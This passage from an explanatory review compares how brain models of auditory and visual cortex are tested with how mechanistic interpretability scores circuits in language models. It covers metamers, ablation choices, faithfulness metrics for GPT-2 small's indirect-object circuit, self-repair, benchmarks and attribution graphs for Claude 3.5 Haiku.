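A single successful network could be a lucky choice, so Tuckute, Feather and colleagues (2023) tested 19 audio networks in *Many but not all deep neural network audio models capture brain responses*. Nine came from other developers, and the team trained the other ten. They used the same 165 sounds, fitting the linear map on 83 and testing it on 82, and repeated this with ten random splits. They also added recordings from 20 more people.

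Fifteen of the 19 networks predicted brain responses better than the filter model. In most of them, the layer that best predicted the primary auditory cortex again came before the layer that best predicted the surrounding areas. The team then shuffled the trained weights within each layer, which keeps the network's structure and the overall range of its weights but destroys what it has learned. Every shuffled network predicted worse than its trained version, and none did better than the filter model.

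The failures are useful because they show that a network can perform its own task well and still fail the test. Three speech recognisers, all trained on clean recordings, predicted brain responses less well than any of the team's main networks. To test whether the lack of noise could explain this, the researchers retrained two of their own designs on speech without background noise, and predictions became worse in all eight comparisons. People usually hear speech against some noise, so this result supports the idea that the demands of everyday listening shape the cortex.

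*Deep neural networks explain spiking activity in auditory cortex* reports that speech recognisers predicted spikes in squirrel monkeys, counted in intervals as short as 20 milliseconds. At most recording sites, they predicted the spikes better than models based on the sound's frequency spectrum. This is consistent with speech recognisers doing worse than other networks on human fMRI, because the monkey study used a different kind of data and compared them with simpler models.

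Most of the 19 networks explained between 60 and 75 per cent of the explainable variance. Newer networks have done better. *Better audio representations are more brain-like* (Pepino, Riera and colleagues, 2025) compared 36 networks on the same two sets of recordings. The best were recent networks trained without human labels to fill in missing pieces of speech, music and other sounds. Across the networks, the correlation between performance on six listening tasks and similarity to the brain was above 0.8. Kell and colleagues had found a similar relationship among 798 versions of their networks.

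Both sets of recordings use the same 165 sounds. If modellers start choosing networks by their scores on these sounds, the sounds will no longer count as held-out data, even if every linear map is tested correctly. Tuckute and colleagues say that brain scores played no part in the design of the networks they tested.

### How much the linear map contributes

Some form of linear map is needed because no unit in the network corresponds to a particular voxel. But because the map is fitted to brain data, it can make a network look more brain-like than it is. It gives large weights to the units that help predict the brain responses and small weights to the rest, so a network could score well even if many of its features have no counterpart in the cortex.

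The shuffled networks still predicted the parts of the cortical response that depend on which frequencies a sound contains. This is unsurprising, since the cochleagram separates the frequencies before the network processes the sound. Training improved predictions most for responses to pitch, speech and music. The gain over a shuffled network is therefore more informative than a high average score, especially for these more complex responses.

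Tuckute and colleagues also used representational similarity analysis, which compares responses without fitting weights. For every pair of sounds, it measures how much the brain's two responses differ and how much the network's two responses differ, then checks whether the two sets of differences agree. Most networks again matched the brain better than the filter model did, but by a small margin, and all were far below the noise ceiling. The two methods often disagreed about which layer best matched a region. It is fairly secure that trained networks resemble the cortex more than the filter model does, but much less secure that a particular layer corresponds to a particular region.

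Researchers often justify using a linear map from a network's units to brain responses by saying that a later brain area could plausibly compute a weighted sum. A more flexible map might also perform much of the computation that the network is supposed to perform. But *Beyond linear regression* (2022) argues that a linear map is not automatically more interpretable or biologically plausible than a nonlinear one. For example, a linear map with small weights on thousands of units can be as hard to interpret as a nonlinear map.

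Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, tested the method where they knew the right answer. They replaced the brain with an artificial vision network and asked which of six network designs best predicted its units. One of the six always had the same design as the target, and there was no measurement noise. The correct design usually scored highest, but for several layers a wrong one did. In one case, a network with recurrent connections, which feed activity back into earlier steps, scored higher than the correct design, although the target had no such connections.

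A researcher who got that result from a real brain might have reported it as evidence for feedback. When Han and colleagues used a similarity measure without a fitted map, the correct design scored highest for every target they tested, though some incorrect designs scored nearly as high. These tests were easier than any brain experiment because the candidates included the correct design. Small differences between networks on brain benchmarks are therefore weak evidence about how the brain is built.

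### Sounds that only the network recognises

Colour scientists call physically different lights that look identical to people metamers. In 2019, Jenelle Feather and colleagues applied the idea to artificial networks. A model metamer produces almost the same activity in a network as a natural stimulus, although the two may be physically very different. If the network is insensitive to the same differences as people are, people should recognise the metamer as the same word or object as the natural stimulus.

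Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, describe how to make one. Let x be a recording of a spoken word and f(x) the network's activity at a chosen layer. The procedure starts with random noise, x′, and repeatedly changes it to reduce

‖f(x′) − f(x)‖,

the distance between the two patterns of activity. The network's weights stay fixed while the sound changes. In a network without feedback, once the activity matches at one layer it also matches at all later ones, so the network gives both sounds the same label. The researchers kept a metamer only if the match was much closer than between random pairs of natural sounds and the network still assigned the correct word.

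Twenty listeners then tried to identify the words, choosing from a list of 793. They could recognise metamers made from early layers, but did much worse with those from late layers, which sound like noise. Tuckute and colleagues had trained their own networks with the same two designs and found that they predicted brain responses well. Vision networks failed in the same way, including some trained without human labels.

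Held-out prediction missed this fault because the held-out sounds were natural, like the calibration sounds. Suppose a voxel's response is 2 × A, where A is a feature of the sound, but the network has learned a different feature, B. If A and B are always equal in natural sounds, a linear map fitted to those sounds will give 2 × B and correctly predict the response to every held-out natural sound. For an artificial sound in which A is 1 and B is 5, however, the predicted response is 10 and the voxel's actual response is 2. Testing on more natural sounds would not expose this error, just as a held-out current of 2.5 could not expose the cubic.

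Across 17 auditory networks, Feather and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.06) between how well a network predicted responses in the auditory cortex and how well people recognised its metamers. The correlation was 0.58 in the regions that respond most to speech, but this was not significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons.

People might also ignore differences in ways peculiar to each individual, so that a sound one person's brain treats as a word is noise to everyone else. Researchers can't check this, because making a metamer requires full access to the system's internal activity. Feather and colleagues argue that networks can at least partly avoid the problem. Adversarial training, in which a network learns from examples slightly altered to make it fail, made the metamers easier for people to recognise, though those from late layers remained harder to recognise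 than natural sounds. Other networks usually couldn't recognise metamers from a standard network's late layers either, which suggests that many of the faults are peculiar to one network and not a necessary result of learning to recognise things.

A model that returned the sound unchanged would pass the metamer test, because its only metamer would be the original sound. Failing the test shows that a network's features are not enough to explain how people recognise words, but the brain may still use those features. The metamer results therefore do not invalidate the predictions of brain responses, but they show that a network can predict responses to natural sounds without matching human perception.

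Skrill, Feather and Norman-Haignere (2026), in *Neural prediction decorrelation reveals that adversarial robustness substantially improves DNN prediction accuracy*, have since run this kind of test with fMRI. They compared a standard network with an adversarially trained one. The two showed no difference on natural sounds, so the researchers synthesised sounds for which the networks made different predictions and measured people's responses to them. The adversarially trained network predicted these responses substantially better in every region they tested.

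### Networks trained directly on brain recordings

With enough recordings, researchers can train a network to predict neural activity directly, instead of training it on a listening task. Drakopoulos, Pellatt and colleagues (2025), in *Modelling neural coding in the auditory midbrain with high resolution and accuracy*, did this for the midbrain, which relays signals from the ear to the cortex, using recordings from anaesthetised gerbils. Their network's simulated responses to speech are nearly perfect. For the cortex, Parida, Wingert and colleagues (2026), in *A low-dimensional, generalizable encoding manifold for auditory cortex*, trained a network on the responses of more than 3,000 ferret neurons to 42 hours of natural sounds. Much of the network's activity followed a few shared patterns, which carried over from one animal to another.

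Rançon, Masquelier and Cottereau (2025) found in *Temporal recurrence as a general mechanism to explain neural responses* that recurrent networks predicted eight sets of auditory recordings from three species better than earlier models did. They suggest that recurrence is key to explaining the responses. The improvement across so many recordings is impressive, but inferring recurrence from a better score is the mistake that Han and colleagues uncovered. An experiment that disrupted feedback in the animals would be more convincing.

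The largest test on new kinds of stimuli comes from vision. Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, built a "digital twin" of the mouse visual cortex, a network that predicts the activity of individual neurons from what a mouse sees, where its eyes point and how it is behaving. They trained its core on more than 900 minutes of recordings of about 66,000 neurons in eight mice watching natural videos. They then froze the core and fitted only the rest of the network to new mice, again using natural videos.

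The tests included still images, moving striped patches, flashing dots and drifting noise. The researchers had used none of these to fit any part of the network, which made the test much harder than one using more video. With 16 minutes of video from a new mouse, the median correlation for the striped patches, adjusted for the noise ceiling, was above 0.55. A network trained from scratch on one mouse needed more than an hour of video to do as well. A correlation of 0.55 corresponds to about 30 per cent of the explainable variance, so the predictions carry over to new stimuli but are far from complete. This result is hard to compare with Kell and colleagues' 69.9 per cent, because predicting single neurons' activity from moment to moment is harder than predicting a voxel's average response.

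The twin also reproduced the preference of many visual neurons for edges at a particular angle. For the 11 per cent of neurons with the strongest preference in the model, the predicted angle typically differed from the measured one by only 4 degrees. The fitted weights also carried some information about anatomy. A simple classifier could use a neuron's weights to identify which of 11 cell types it belonged to with 32 per cent accuracy, against 9 per cent by chance. Cell types lie at different depths, where image quality also differs, so the researchers checked that the weights added information beyond depth alone. They had not trained the network on anatomical data, so this is a more independent test than another comparison of activity.

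The twin predicted responses well, but its internal workings only partly resembled those of the visual system. In *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) showed the twin moving patterns and compared the activity at each stage with recordings from mice. The recurrent stage resembled the visual cortex most closely. Earlier layers contained many units that stayed strongly active whatever the pattern, for which they found no counterpart in the animals. The final stage, which turns the network's features into predictions for each neuron, achieved its accuracy with many specialised features instead of a biologically plausible mechanism. They call the network a "partial digital twin".

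Comparing the early layers with the retina is somewhat harsh, since Wang, Fahey and colleagues trained the network only on recordings from the cortex and describe it as a functional twin. The finding about the final stage is a more serious problem for anyone who wants to use the twin as an explanation. This stage is fitted separately to each mouse, so some of the accuracy comes from a flexible map between the network and the brain, as in the auditory studies.

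## The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small and its faithfulness score

The components of a circuit explanation are parts of the network being explained, so it needs no fitted map like the one between an artificial network and the brain. In the best-known example, from 2022, Wang and colleagues explained how GPT-2 small completes one kind of sentence. The network was released in 2019 and was already tiny next to the leading models of 2022, but researchers still use this circuit to try out new methods and scores.

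### From two names to one answer

Given the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. Wang and colleagues generated sentences like this from 15 templates, with random names, places and objects. A simple algorithm gets the right answer by listing the names, crossing out any that appears twice, and outputting the remaining name.

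They scored the network by its logit difference:

logit difference = logit of the correct name − logit of the other name.

The logit difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, which makes the correct name about 35 times as probable as the other one. The network gave the correct name the higher probability in 99.3 per cent of the sentences. Its average probability for that name was only 49 per cent, because many other words could come next. The logit difference compares only the two names, so a circuit that accounts for it explains why one name was more probable than the other, but not why the network was likely to output a name at all.

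The circuit contains 26 of the network's 144 attention heads, in seven classes.

| Class | Where the heads act | Proposed job |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | The word after the first "John" | Copy information about "John" to that word |
| Duplicate token heads | The second "John" | Find the first "John" and signal the repetition |
| Induction heads | The second "John" | Send a similar signal, using the previous token heads' copy |
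| S-inhibition heads | The last word | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name movers | The last word | Attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
| Negative name movers | The last word | Push the output away from the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | The last word | Copy the name if the name movers stop working |

In the example, the duplicate token heads and induction heads act at the second "John" and record where the first one was. The four S-inhibition heads (the S stands for the subject of the sentence) carry this information to the last word, "to". There it makes the three name movers attend mostly to "Mary" instead of either "John", and they raise the logit of "Mary". The two negative name movers lower the same logit. Wang and colleagues speculate that they keep the network from being too confident, since a confident wrong answer greatly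 increases the training loss.

To find these heads, the researchers worked backwards from the output using path patching, which replaces a head's output with the one it produces on a different prompt, but only along chosen routes through the network. This separates a head's direct influence on the logits from its influence through other heads. They then checked whether the heads did what they were named for. For instance, they calculated what each name mover would output if it attended entirely to a single name. That name was among the five most likely next tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

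The explanation covers only the attention heads. The researchers left all the MLP layers in place in every test of the circuit, although the network cannot do the task without those after the first. The circuit therefore describes much more about how information moves between words than about how the network processes it at each word.

### Zero, mean and resample ablation

To score the circuit, researchers replace the output of each head outside it, and they have to choose the replacement. Suppose that one number in a head's output is 7 on the example sentence, averages 5 over a set of reference sentences and is 4 on one of them. Zero ablation changes the 7 to 0, mean ablation changes it to 5, and resample ablation changes it to 4. Mean and resample ablation both remove what is particular to the example, but resample ablation also adds what is particular to another sentence.

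Wang and colleagues used mean ablation, averaging over reference sentences that had the same templates as the task sentences but three different names, such as Gary, Nora and Naomi. If they had averaged over the task sentences, the averages would still have carried the information that one name appears twice, because every task sentence repeats a name. A head outside the circuit could then have kept supplying part of the answer.

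They also ablated by position, leaving each head in the circuit intact only at the words where it has a role in the explanation and replacing its output with the average elsewhere. The circuit makes up 1.1 per cent of the network's pairs of heads and word positions.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Let M be the full network, C the circuit, and F the average logit difference. Wang and colleagues measured faithfulness by the gap

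|F(M) − F(C)|,

which should be small. F(M) was 3.56 and the gap was 0.46, so F(C) was 3.10. As a share of the full network's logit difference, that is 3.10 / 3.56, or 87 per cent.

Faithfulness can't detect a missing duplicate. Suppose that a network contains two copies of the same mechanism and needs only one of them. A circuit with one copy is perfectly faithful but leaves out half of what the network uses. Completeness therefore requires that

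|F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)|

be small for every set K of components in the circuit, where "\ K" means "with K ablated". If K is the copy in the circuit, the circuit has nothing left to work with, while the full network carries on with the other copy, and the difference is large.

Testing every K is impractical because 26 heads allow about 67 million sets, even if each head counts as one unit. When Wang and colleagues ablated random sets, or one class at a time, the circuit and the network scored similarly. They then used a search that added one component at a time to maximize the gap between the two scores, and found sets with gaps of up to 3.09, close to the network's original logit difference of 3.56. Most of these sets mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers could not explain them. They acknowledge that the circuit therefore fails the strictest version of their test.

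Later papers often check completeness only for the case where K is the whole circuit. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) scales the scores so that a perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. A completeness of 0 means that the network without the circuit does no better than a network with everything ablated. This check is quick to calculate, but it would miss the sets that the search found.

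Minimality requires that each component v make a difference in at least one situation. For every v there should be some set K of other circuit components for which

|F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)|

is large. Every component in the circuit changed the logit difference by at least 1 per cent of its original value. This is a low bar, especially as the researchers could choose a different K for each component to bring out its effect.

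Wang and colleagues also predicted that if the network works by picking the name that appears only once, it should make more errors when both names appear twice. They added a sentence about Mary between the two clauses, and the network then gave the wrong name a higher probability 23.4 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. When the added sentence mentioned John instead, the error rate was only 0.4 per cent, so adding a sentence does not by itself explain the errors. This is good evidence that the network relies on repetition, but weaker evidence for the role of these 26 heads, because any circuit that detects repeated names would lead to the same prediction.

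### One circuit with many scores

The 87 per cent depends on how the researchers measured it. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same ablation method. They then rescored the indirect-object circuit in several ways.

| Change to the method | Effect on the circuit's score |
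|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of nodes | Much higher |
| Use resample instead of mean ablation | Lower, though not significantly so for edges |
| Ablate at every word position instead of only the specified ones | Lower |
| Average over more reference sentences | Higher |
| Test sentences that mention the repeated name first | Higher |
| Calculate a percentage for each sentence, then average | Much higher |

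Ablating a node changes what every later component receives from it, while ablating an edge changes only what one component receives from another. With edge ablation, a head can therefore send its normal output to one component and a replacement to another. Wang and colleagues described their circuit in terms of edges but tested it by ablating nodes. Miller and colleagues ablated edges at the specified word positions, which is the test closest to what the explanation claims, and the median faithfulness score was well over 100 per cent.

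The order of averaging matters because some sentences have a logit difference close to zero. If the network's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1, the averages are 2.05 and 2, so the circuit recovers 98 per cent. Calculating a percentage for each sentence first gives scores of 75 and 1,000 per cent, with an average of 538. Some real sentences had scores in the tens of thousands of per cent. Averaging first, as Wang and colleagues did, is more sensible, but it hides how much the results vary between sentences. On many sentences the circuit's output was far from the network's, and errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out.

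Some of these choices have a right answer, such as testing a claim about edges on edges. Others depend on what the researcher wants to explain. Miller and colleagues demonstrated this with a tiny transformer for which two different circuits are both correct. Its weights came from a known program, and at each position it outputs the proportion of earlier characters that are the letter x. One edge carries only each character's position, which is the same for every text. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the circuit must include the edge. Resample ablation replaces it with an identical copy, so the circuit can leave the edge out.

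Mean ablation, as used to test the indirect-object circuit, preserves the information that a name should come next. The 87 per cent score therefore measures only how well the circuit selects the right name, given that a name comes next. It doesn't mean that the circuit explains 87 per cent of how GPT-2 small completes the sentence.

### Scores above 1

A circuit can also have a much larger logit difference than the network it is meant to explain. Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, studied how a small language model, Pythia-70m, handles text such as "After the politician signed the bill". A comma could come next, if the bill is what the politician signed, or "the bill" could be the subject of a new clause. The circuit consisted of 65 features, which are patterns that a separately trained program extracts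 from the network's activations.

Their formula also uses a baseline, the empty circuit ∅, in which everything is ablated:

faithfulness = average of [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)].

Here m is the logit difference between the two continuations. Subtracting the baseline excludes any preference that remains when all the features are removed. An empty circuit scores 0, and one that matches the network's preference scores 1. This circuit scored 3.48, so its preference, measured from the baseline, was about three and a half times the network's. Another circuit, for a different type of ambiguous sentence, scored 0.20.

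A circuit can easily score above 1 if it leaves out components that work against the answer. Suppose some components add 5 to a logit difference and others subtract 3, for a total of 2. A circuit with only the helpful components has a logit difference of 5 and a faithfulness of 2.5, but it is a worse account of the network than one that scores 1, because it omits the components that subtract 3. Hanna and Mueller think their circuit probably lacked many of the features that favour the comma. When they admitted more features, the score slowly approached 1, but reaching it took many hundreds of features, too many to interpret by hand. Some of the excess may also come from the formula, which computes a ratio for each sentence and then averages the ratios. Miller and colleagues found that this order raises scores.

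Hanna and Mueller did not claim to have found the whole mechanism, and their main conclusions rest on another experiment. In it, they reversed the network's preference between the two readings by turning selected features up or down. Changing the same number of random features had almost no effect. The result also held on a larger set of nearly 8,000 sentences of each type.

### Testing the description as well as the parts

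The circuit's faithfulness score of 87 per cent depends on which components stay active, not on the functions attributed to them. Swapping the labels of the name movers and the S-inhibition heads would therefore leave the score unchanged. In 2022, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues proposed a stricter method that also tests the description, in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*.

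The researcher writes the explanation as a diagram of simple steps and matches each step to part of the network. A program then replaces the activations of each part with activations from another input that should be equivalent if the explanation is right. Where the explanation treats something as irrelevant, the replacement activations can come from any input. If the network's performance falls a lot after the replacements, the explanation leaves out something the network uses.

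One claim about the circuit is that the duplicate token heads and induction heads send the position of the first "John", not the name itself. If so, replacing their outputs with those from a sentence with different names in the same positions should work just as well. Wang and colleagues tried one such replacement. Changing the names had less than 8 per cent of the effect of patching the S-inhibition heads, while changing the positions had at least 88 per cent. This supports their account of what the signal contains, which the faithfulness score could not do. Causal scrubbing makes such replacements throughout the network at once.

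The full method treats each route from input to output separately. Miller and colleagues point out that the number of routes grows exponentially with the number of layers, which often makes the method impractical. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, ranks the method as the most permissive of three formal tests. The strictest, full causal abstraction, requires the explanation and the network to agree under a wider range of interventions.

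Another criticism, made in the post *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing*, is that scrubbing cannot distinguish two explanations that give the same answer for every input, as two different methods of sorting a list do. A reply to the post says that it can if the explanation divides the sorting method into steps and assigns them to different parts of the network, which would mean that a detailed explanation faces a harder test than a vague one.

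### Self-repair

While looking for heads they might have missed, Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once. The logit difference fell by only 5 per cent, because other heads had started to copy the name. They added the eight most important of these to the circuit as backup name movers. They guessed that the backups arose from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that it does not depend on any one part.

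McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter language model trained without dropout. When they ablated one attention layer, a later one often contributed more to the answer. Dropout may encourage this behaviour but is not necessary for it.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the compensation for single heads on ordinary text. A head's direct effect is the amount that its own output adds to the logit of the correct next token. Then

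self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect.

If ablating a head with a direct effect of 0.5 lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Self-repair has been found in models of several families and sizes. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the network did better without the head.

A spare part taking over is only one cause of self-repair. Before computing the final logits, the network divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Ablating a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division enlarges whatever is left. Rushing and Nanda attribute possibly 30 per cent of self-repair to this step. In the indirect-object circuit, *Copy Suppression* (2023) traces 39 per cent of the compensation for ablated name movers to the two negative heads. These heads suppress a name that other heads have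 promoted, so when the name movers stop promoting "Mary", the negative heads suppress it less.

Self-repair makes it risky to rank components by how much damage ablating them does. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) found that ablating the name movers as a group lowered the logit difference by 0.14, whereas ablating the backups lowered it by 0.74, which would make the backups look like the main mechanism. They then repeated the ablations while holding various later components at their normal values, so that these could not compensate. The average effect was now 1.16 for the name movers and 0.60 for the backups. The name movers again ranked first, but the backups also seem to do some work when the name movers are intact, so "backup" is a slightly misleading name.

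Neuroscientists who silence a group of cells have the same problem. Other cells may compensate, and the researchers cannot hold the rest of the brain at its normal activity to check whether they did.

### A common benchmark

Faithfulness scores from different papers were hard to compare because there were so many ways to calculate them. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which fixes the tasks, the target networks and the formula. It also pairs each test prompt with a specific altered prompt that supplies the replacement activations. The indirect-object task is one of the benchmark's four main tasks.

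Researchers submit circuits of nine sizes, from 0.1 to 50 per cent of the network's components. The benchmark calculates the faithfulness f of each, with the empty circuit as baseline, and plots it against size. It then summarises the curve in two ways:

CPR = area under the curve of f,

CMD = area between the curve and 1.

A high CPR (circuit performance ratio) means the circuits do the task well. A low CMD (circuit–model distance) means they behave like the full network. Circuits with a constant f of 2 would have a CPR of 2, which looks excellent, but a CMD of 1, which is as bad as the CMD of circuits with a constant f of 0.

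*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports results for eight methods submitted by three teams. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, random circuits had a CMD of 0.75, where lower is better, and most of the submitted methods scored 0.02 or 0.03. The random circuits provide a null baseline, which much of the work on brain models lacked, and their poor score shows that a circuit does not score well on this task automatically.

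One method had a CMD of 0.03 and also the highest CPR, 2.43. It must have selected different circuits for each measure, because circuits whose faithfulness stays close to 1 also have a CPR close to 1. Arad and colleagues suggest using CPR to find components that help with a task, and CMD to explain how the network does the task. By that standard, only CMD measures how good an explanation is.

The benchmark also keeps a private test set, with names and objects that do not appear in the public data. This makes it hard to tune a circuit to particular words, but a circuit can still fail on other kinds of sentence. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports results for automatically discovered circuits that contain 5 per cent of GPT-2's edges. A circuit found on sentences about two people scored 0.07 on more sentences of the same form and −0.62 on sentences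 that included a third person. The search method or the circuit's small size may partly explain these results, since 0.07 is already a poor score, but the further drop is a reason to test circuits on more than one form of sentence.

### What researchers added in 2026

Vaidyanathan and colleagues argue that faithfulness should have company. It measures what a circuit can do with the rest of the network ablated, but not how much the intact network needs it. They add a score called kill, for which they ablate the circuit and leave everything else running:

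kill = [F(M) − F(M \ C)] / [F(M) − F(∅)].

A kill of 1 means that ablating the circuit does as much damage as ablating every component that could have been in it. A circuit might score this high just because it contains parts that the network uses for everything, so their second score, net, subtracts the average damage that ablating the same circuit does to other tasks. They also object that CPR and CMD give the step from 50 to 51 per cent of the network as much weight as the step from 1 to 2 per cent, even though circuits are meant to be small. Their alternative summary gives small circuits more weight.

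Some studies now use stricter null baselines. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared each of 75 circuits with 100 random sets of edges of the same size, and every circuit beat all 100. These results are unlikely to be due to chance, but another carefully chosen circuit might still do as well.

Researchers have also begun to optimize for faithfulness. *MechRL* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a program to remove edges from GPT-2 small, with the faithfulness of the remaining circuit as the reward. Because the program is trained to raise this score, a high score on the training prompts is only a calibration result.

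The indirect-object circuit is now a poor test for AI agents that search for circuits, because an agent that reports the right heads may have remembered them instead of finding them. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) quotes an answer in which GPT-5 describes the name movers and S-inhibition heads from memory but wrongly credits the work to Anthropic.

No single standard has replaced the old faithfulness score. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues, proposes a five-dimension framework for evaluating claims of this kind.

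### The case for faithfulness

The faithfulness score has faults, but it comes from an experiment on the target network itself. Most of the evidence for brain models is a resemblance between two sets of recordings, and the networks that predicted auditory cortex showed that this resemblance can be substantial without a shared mechanism. McGrath and colleagues note that ablation has close parallels in neuroscience and that some researchers have proposed ablation as a gold standard for interpretability.

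The interventions are also far more exact than any that neuroscientists have used to test a brain model. The builders of the cortical column could cut a single set of connections only in their simulation, but researchers can do the equivalent in GPT-2 small itself by ablating an edge. Most of the tubes in the rabbit experiments missed their target, while an ablation reaches the intended head at the intended word every time. The researcher can also undo it and try another on the same sentence.

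GPT-2 small is public and takes little compute to run, so other researchers can repeat the whole test. Miller and colleagues could show how fragile the 87 per cent score was because they had the same network, circuit and templates. A critic of the cortical column cannot rerun the whisker experiments on the same rats to try a different analysis. Faithfulness therefore looks fragile partly because it has been inspected more closely, and the comparisons with animals might look just as fragile if anyone could vary them so freely.

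Exact interventions still need careful interpretation. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) lists three requirements for ablating a single head to support a causal claim. The researcher must check what the software actually sets to zero, use a measure that isn't already near its minimum or maximum, and compare the head with matched controls on data not used to choose the head.

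## Attribution graphs and the use of a substitute model

The indirect-object circuit does not explain what the MLP layers of GPT-2 small compute. A neuron in a transformer is a unit of an MLP layer that outputs one number. Many neurons appear to be polysemantic, which means that they respond to several unrelated things, so an MLP layer is hard to explain one neuron at a time. The usual explanation for polysemanticity is superposition, the idea that a network has more concepts to represent than neurons, and so spreads each concept over many neurons.

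Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude language models, responded by building a substitute for the target network that is easier to interpret, and tracing circuits in the substitute. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model released in October 2024. Like a brain model, the substitute has to reproduce activity recorded from the system it stands in for, and it could do so by a different mechanism.

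### A substitute for the MLP layers

The substitute keeps the target network's attention heads but replaces its MLP layers with a transcoder. This is a separately trained network that reads the input to an MLP layer and predicts the layer's output by way of features, most of which are inactive on any given token. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, had already built circuits from such features. Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer but can contribute to the output of that MLP layer and every later one. The prediction for layer k is

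ŷₖ = W₁ₖa₁ + W₂ₖa₂ + … + Wₖₖaₖ,

where aⱼ is the activity of the features at layer j and Wⱼₖ holds the weights from those features to layer k. Training minimises

squared prediction error + λ × penalty for active features.

A larger λ leaves fewer features active, which makes the substitute easier to read but less accurate. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token. Every weight in that transcoder is a free parameter calibrated on the target network's activations, unlike the weights in the indirect-object circuit.

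Ameisen and colleagues tested how well the substitute works alone, with a smaller, 18-layer research model as the target. Their best version gave the same most likely next token as the target on 50 per cent of the test prompts. They used only prompts for which the target predicted the correct token with a probability below 80 per cent, so easy tokens did not inflate the figure.

### Error terms and the graph of influences

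A substitute that gives a different answer from its target half the time is a poor guide to any particular answer, so the researchers correct it separately for each prompt. For example, if one number in an MLP layer's output is 10 and the transcoder predicts 8 (invented numbers), they add an error term of 2 to make the total exactly right. They also fix the attention patterns, meaning how much each head attends to each word, at their values in the target network.

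After these corrections, the substitute's output on that prompt matches the target's exactly. This match is no evidence that the features are right, because a transcoder with random weights would match just as well once the researchers had added back its much larger errors. It is more useful to measure how much the output depends on the error terms.

To find out, the researchers draw an attribution graph, whose nodes are the active features, the tokens of the prompt, the error terms and the likely outputs. With the attention patterns fixed, influences on a feature simply add up:

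input to feature t = Σ aₛ · wₛₜ,

where aₛ is the activity of source s and wₛₜ is the weight from s to t. If a feature for Texas receives 4 from features for Dallas, 1 from features for "state" and 1 from an error term, then a sixth of its input has no explanation.

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to summarise the unexplained part. The completeness score measures how much of the direct input to the important nodes comes from features and tokens rather than errors. It is unrelated to Wang and colleagues' completeness test. The replacement score is stricter and counts only influence that runs all the way from the prompt to the output through features. In one example graph, for a sentence ending in "available via telephone", the completeness score was 0.80 and the replacement score was 0.61. The replacement score is lower because the unexplained share grows with each step of a path. If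 features account for 80 per cent of the input at each of two steps, they account for only 64 per cent of the influence along the whole path.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so a program prunes the graph to the nodes and edges that most influence the output. The default setting removes about 90 per cent of the nodes and loses about 20 per cent of the behaviour explained. For one made-up acronym, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87, and the default graph, with 55 nodes, scored 0.70.

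The researchers then label the features by hand, group similar ones and draw a simplified diagram. They chose not to score these diagrams, partly because they leave out "boring" but necessary features, such as those that activate when a prompt is about arithmetic. The explanation most readers see therefore has no score comparable to the indirect-object circuit's 87 per cent.

### From Dallas to Austin

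Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin". It might reach this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or it might have memorised the connection between the two cities. Lindsey and colleagues' graph contained both routes. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to promote "Austin". The graph also had direct connections from Dallas to Austin.

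All of this describes the substitute model. To test whether the description also holds for Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers changed the same groups of features in Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. They chose the labels and groups before they measured the results.

| What the graph showed | Change made in the target network | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas features activate Texas features | Inhibit the Dallas features | Texas features weaken, features for naming a capital hardly change, and the answer becomes another state capital |
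| "Capital" features activate features for naming a capital | Inhibit the "capital" features | Features for naming a capital weaken, and Texas features hardly change |
| Features for naming a capital limit the answer to capitals | Inhibit these features | The answer is no longer a capital |
| The answer depends on the Texas features | Replace them with California features, taken from a prompt about Oakland | The answer becomes "Sacramento" |

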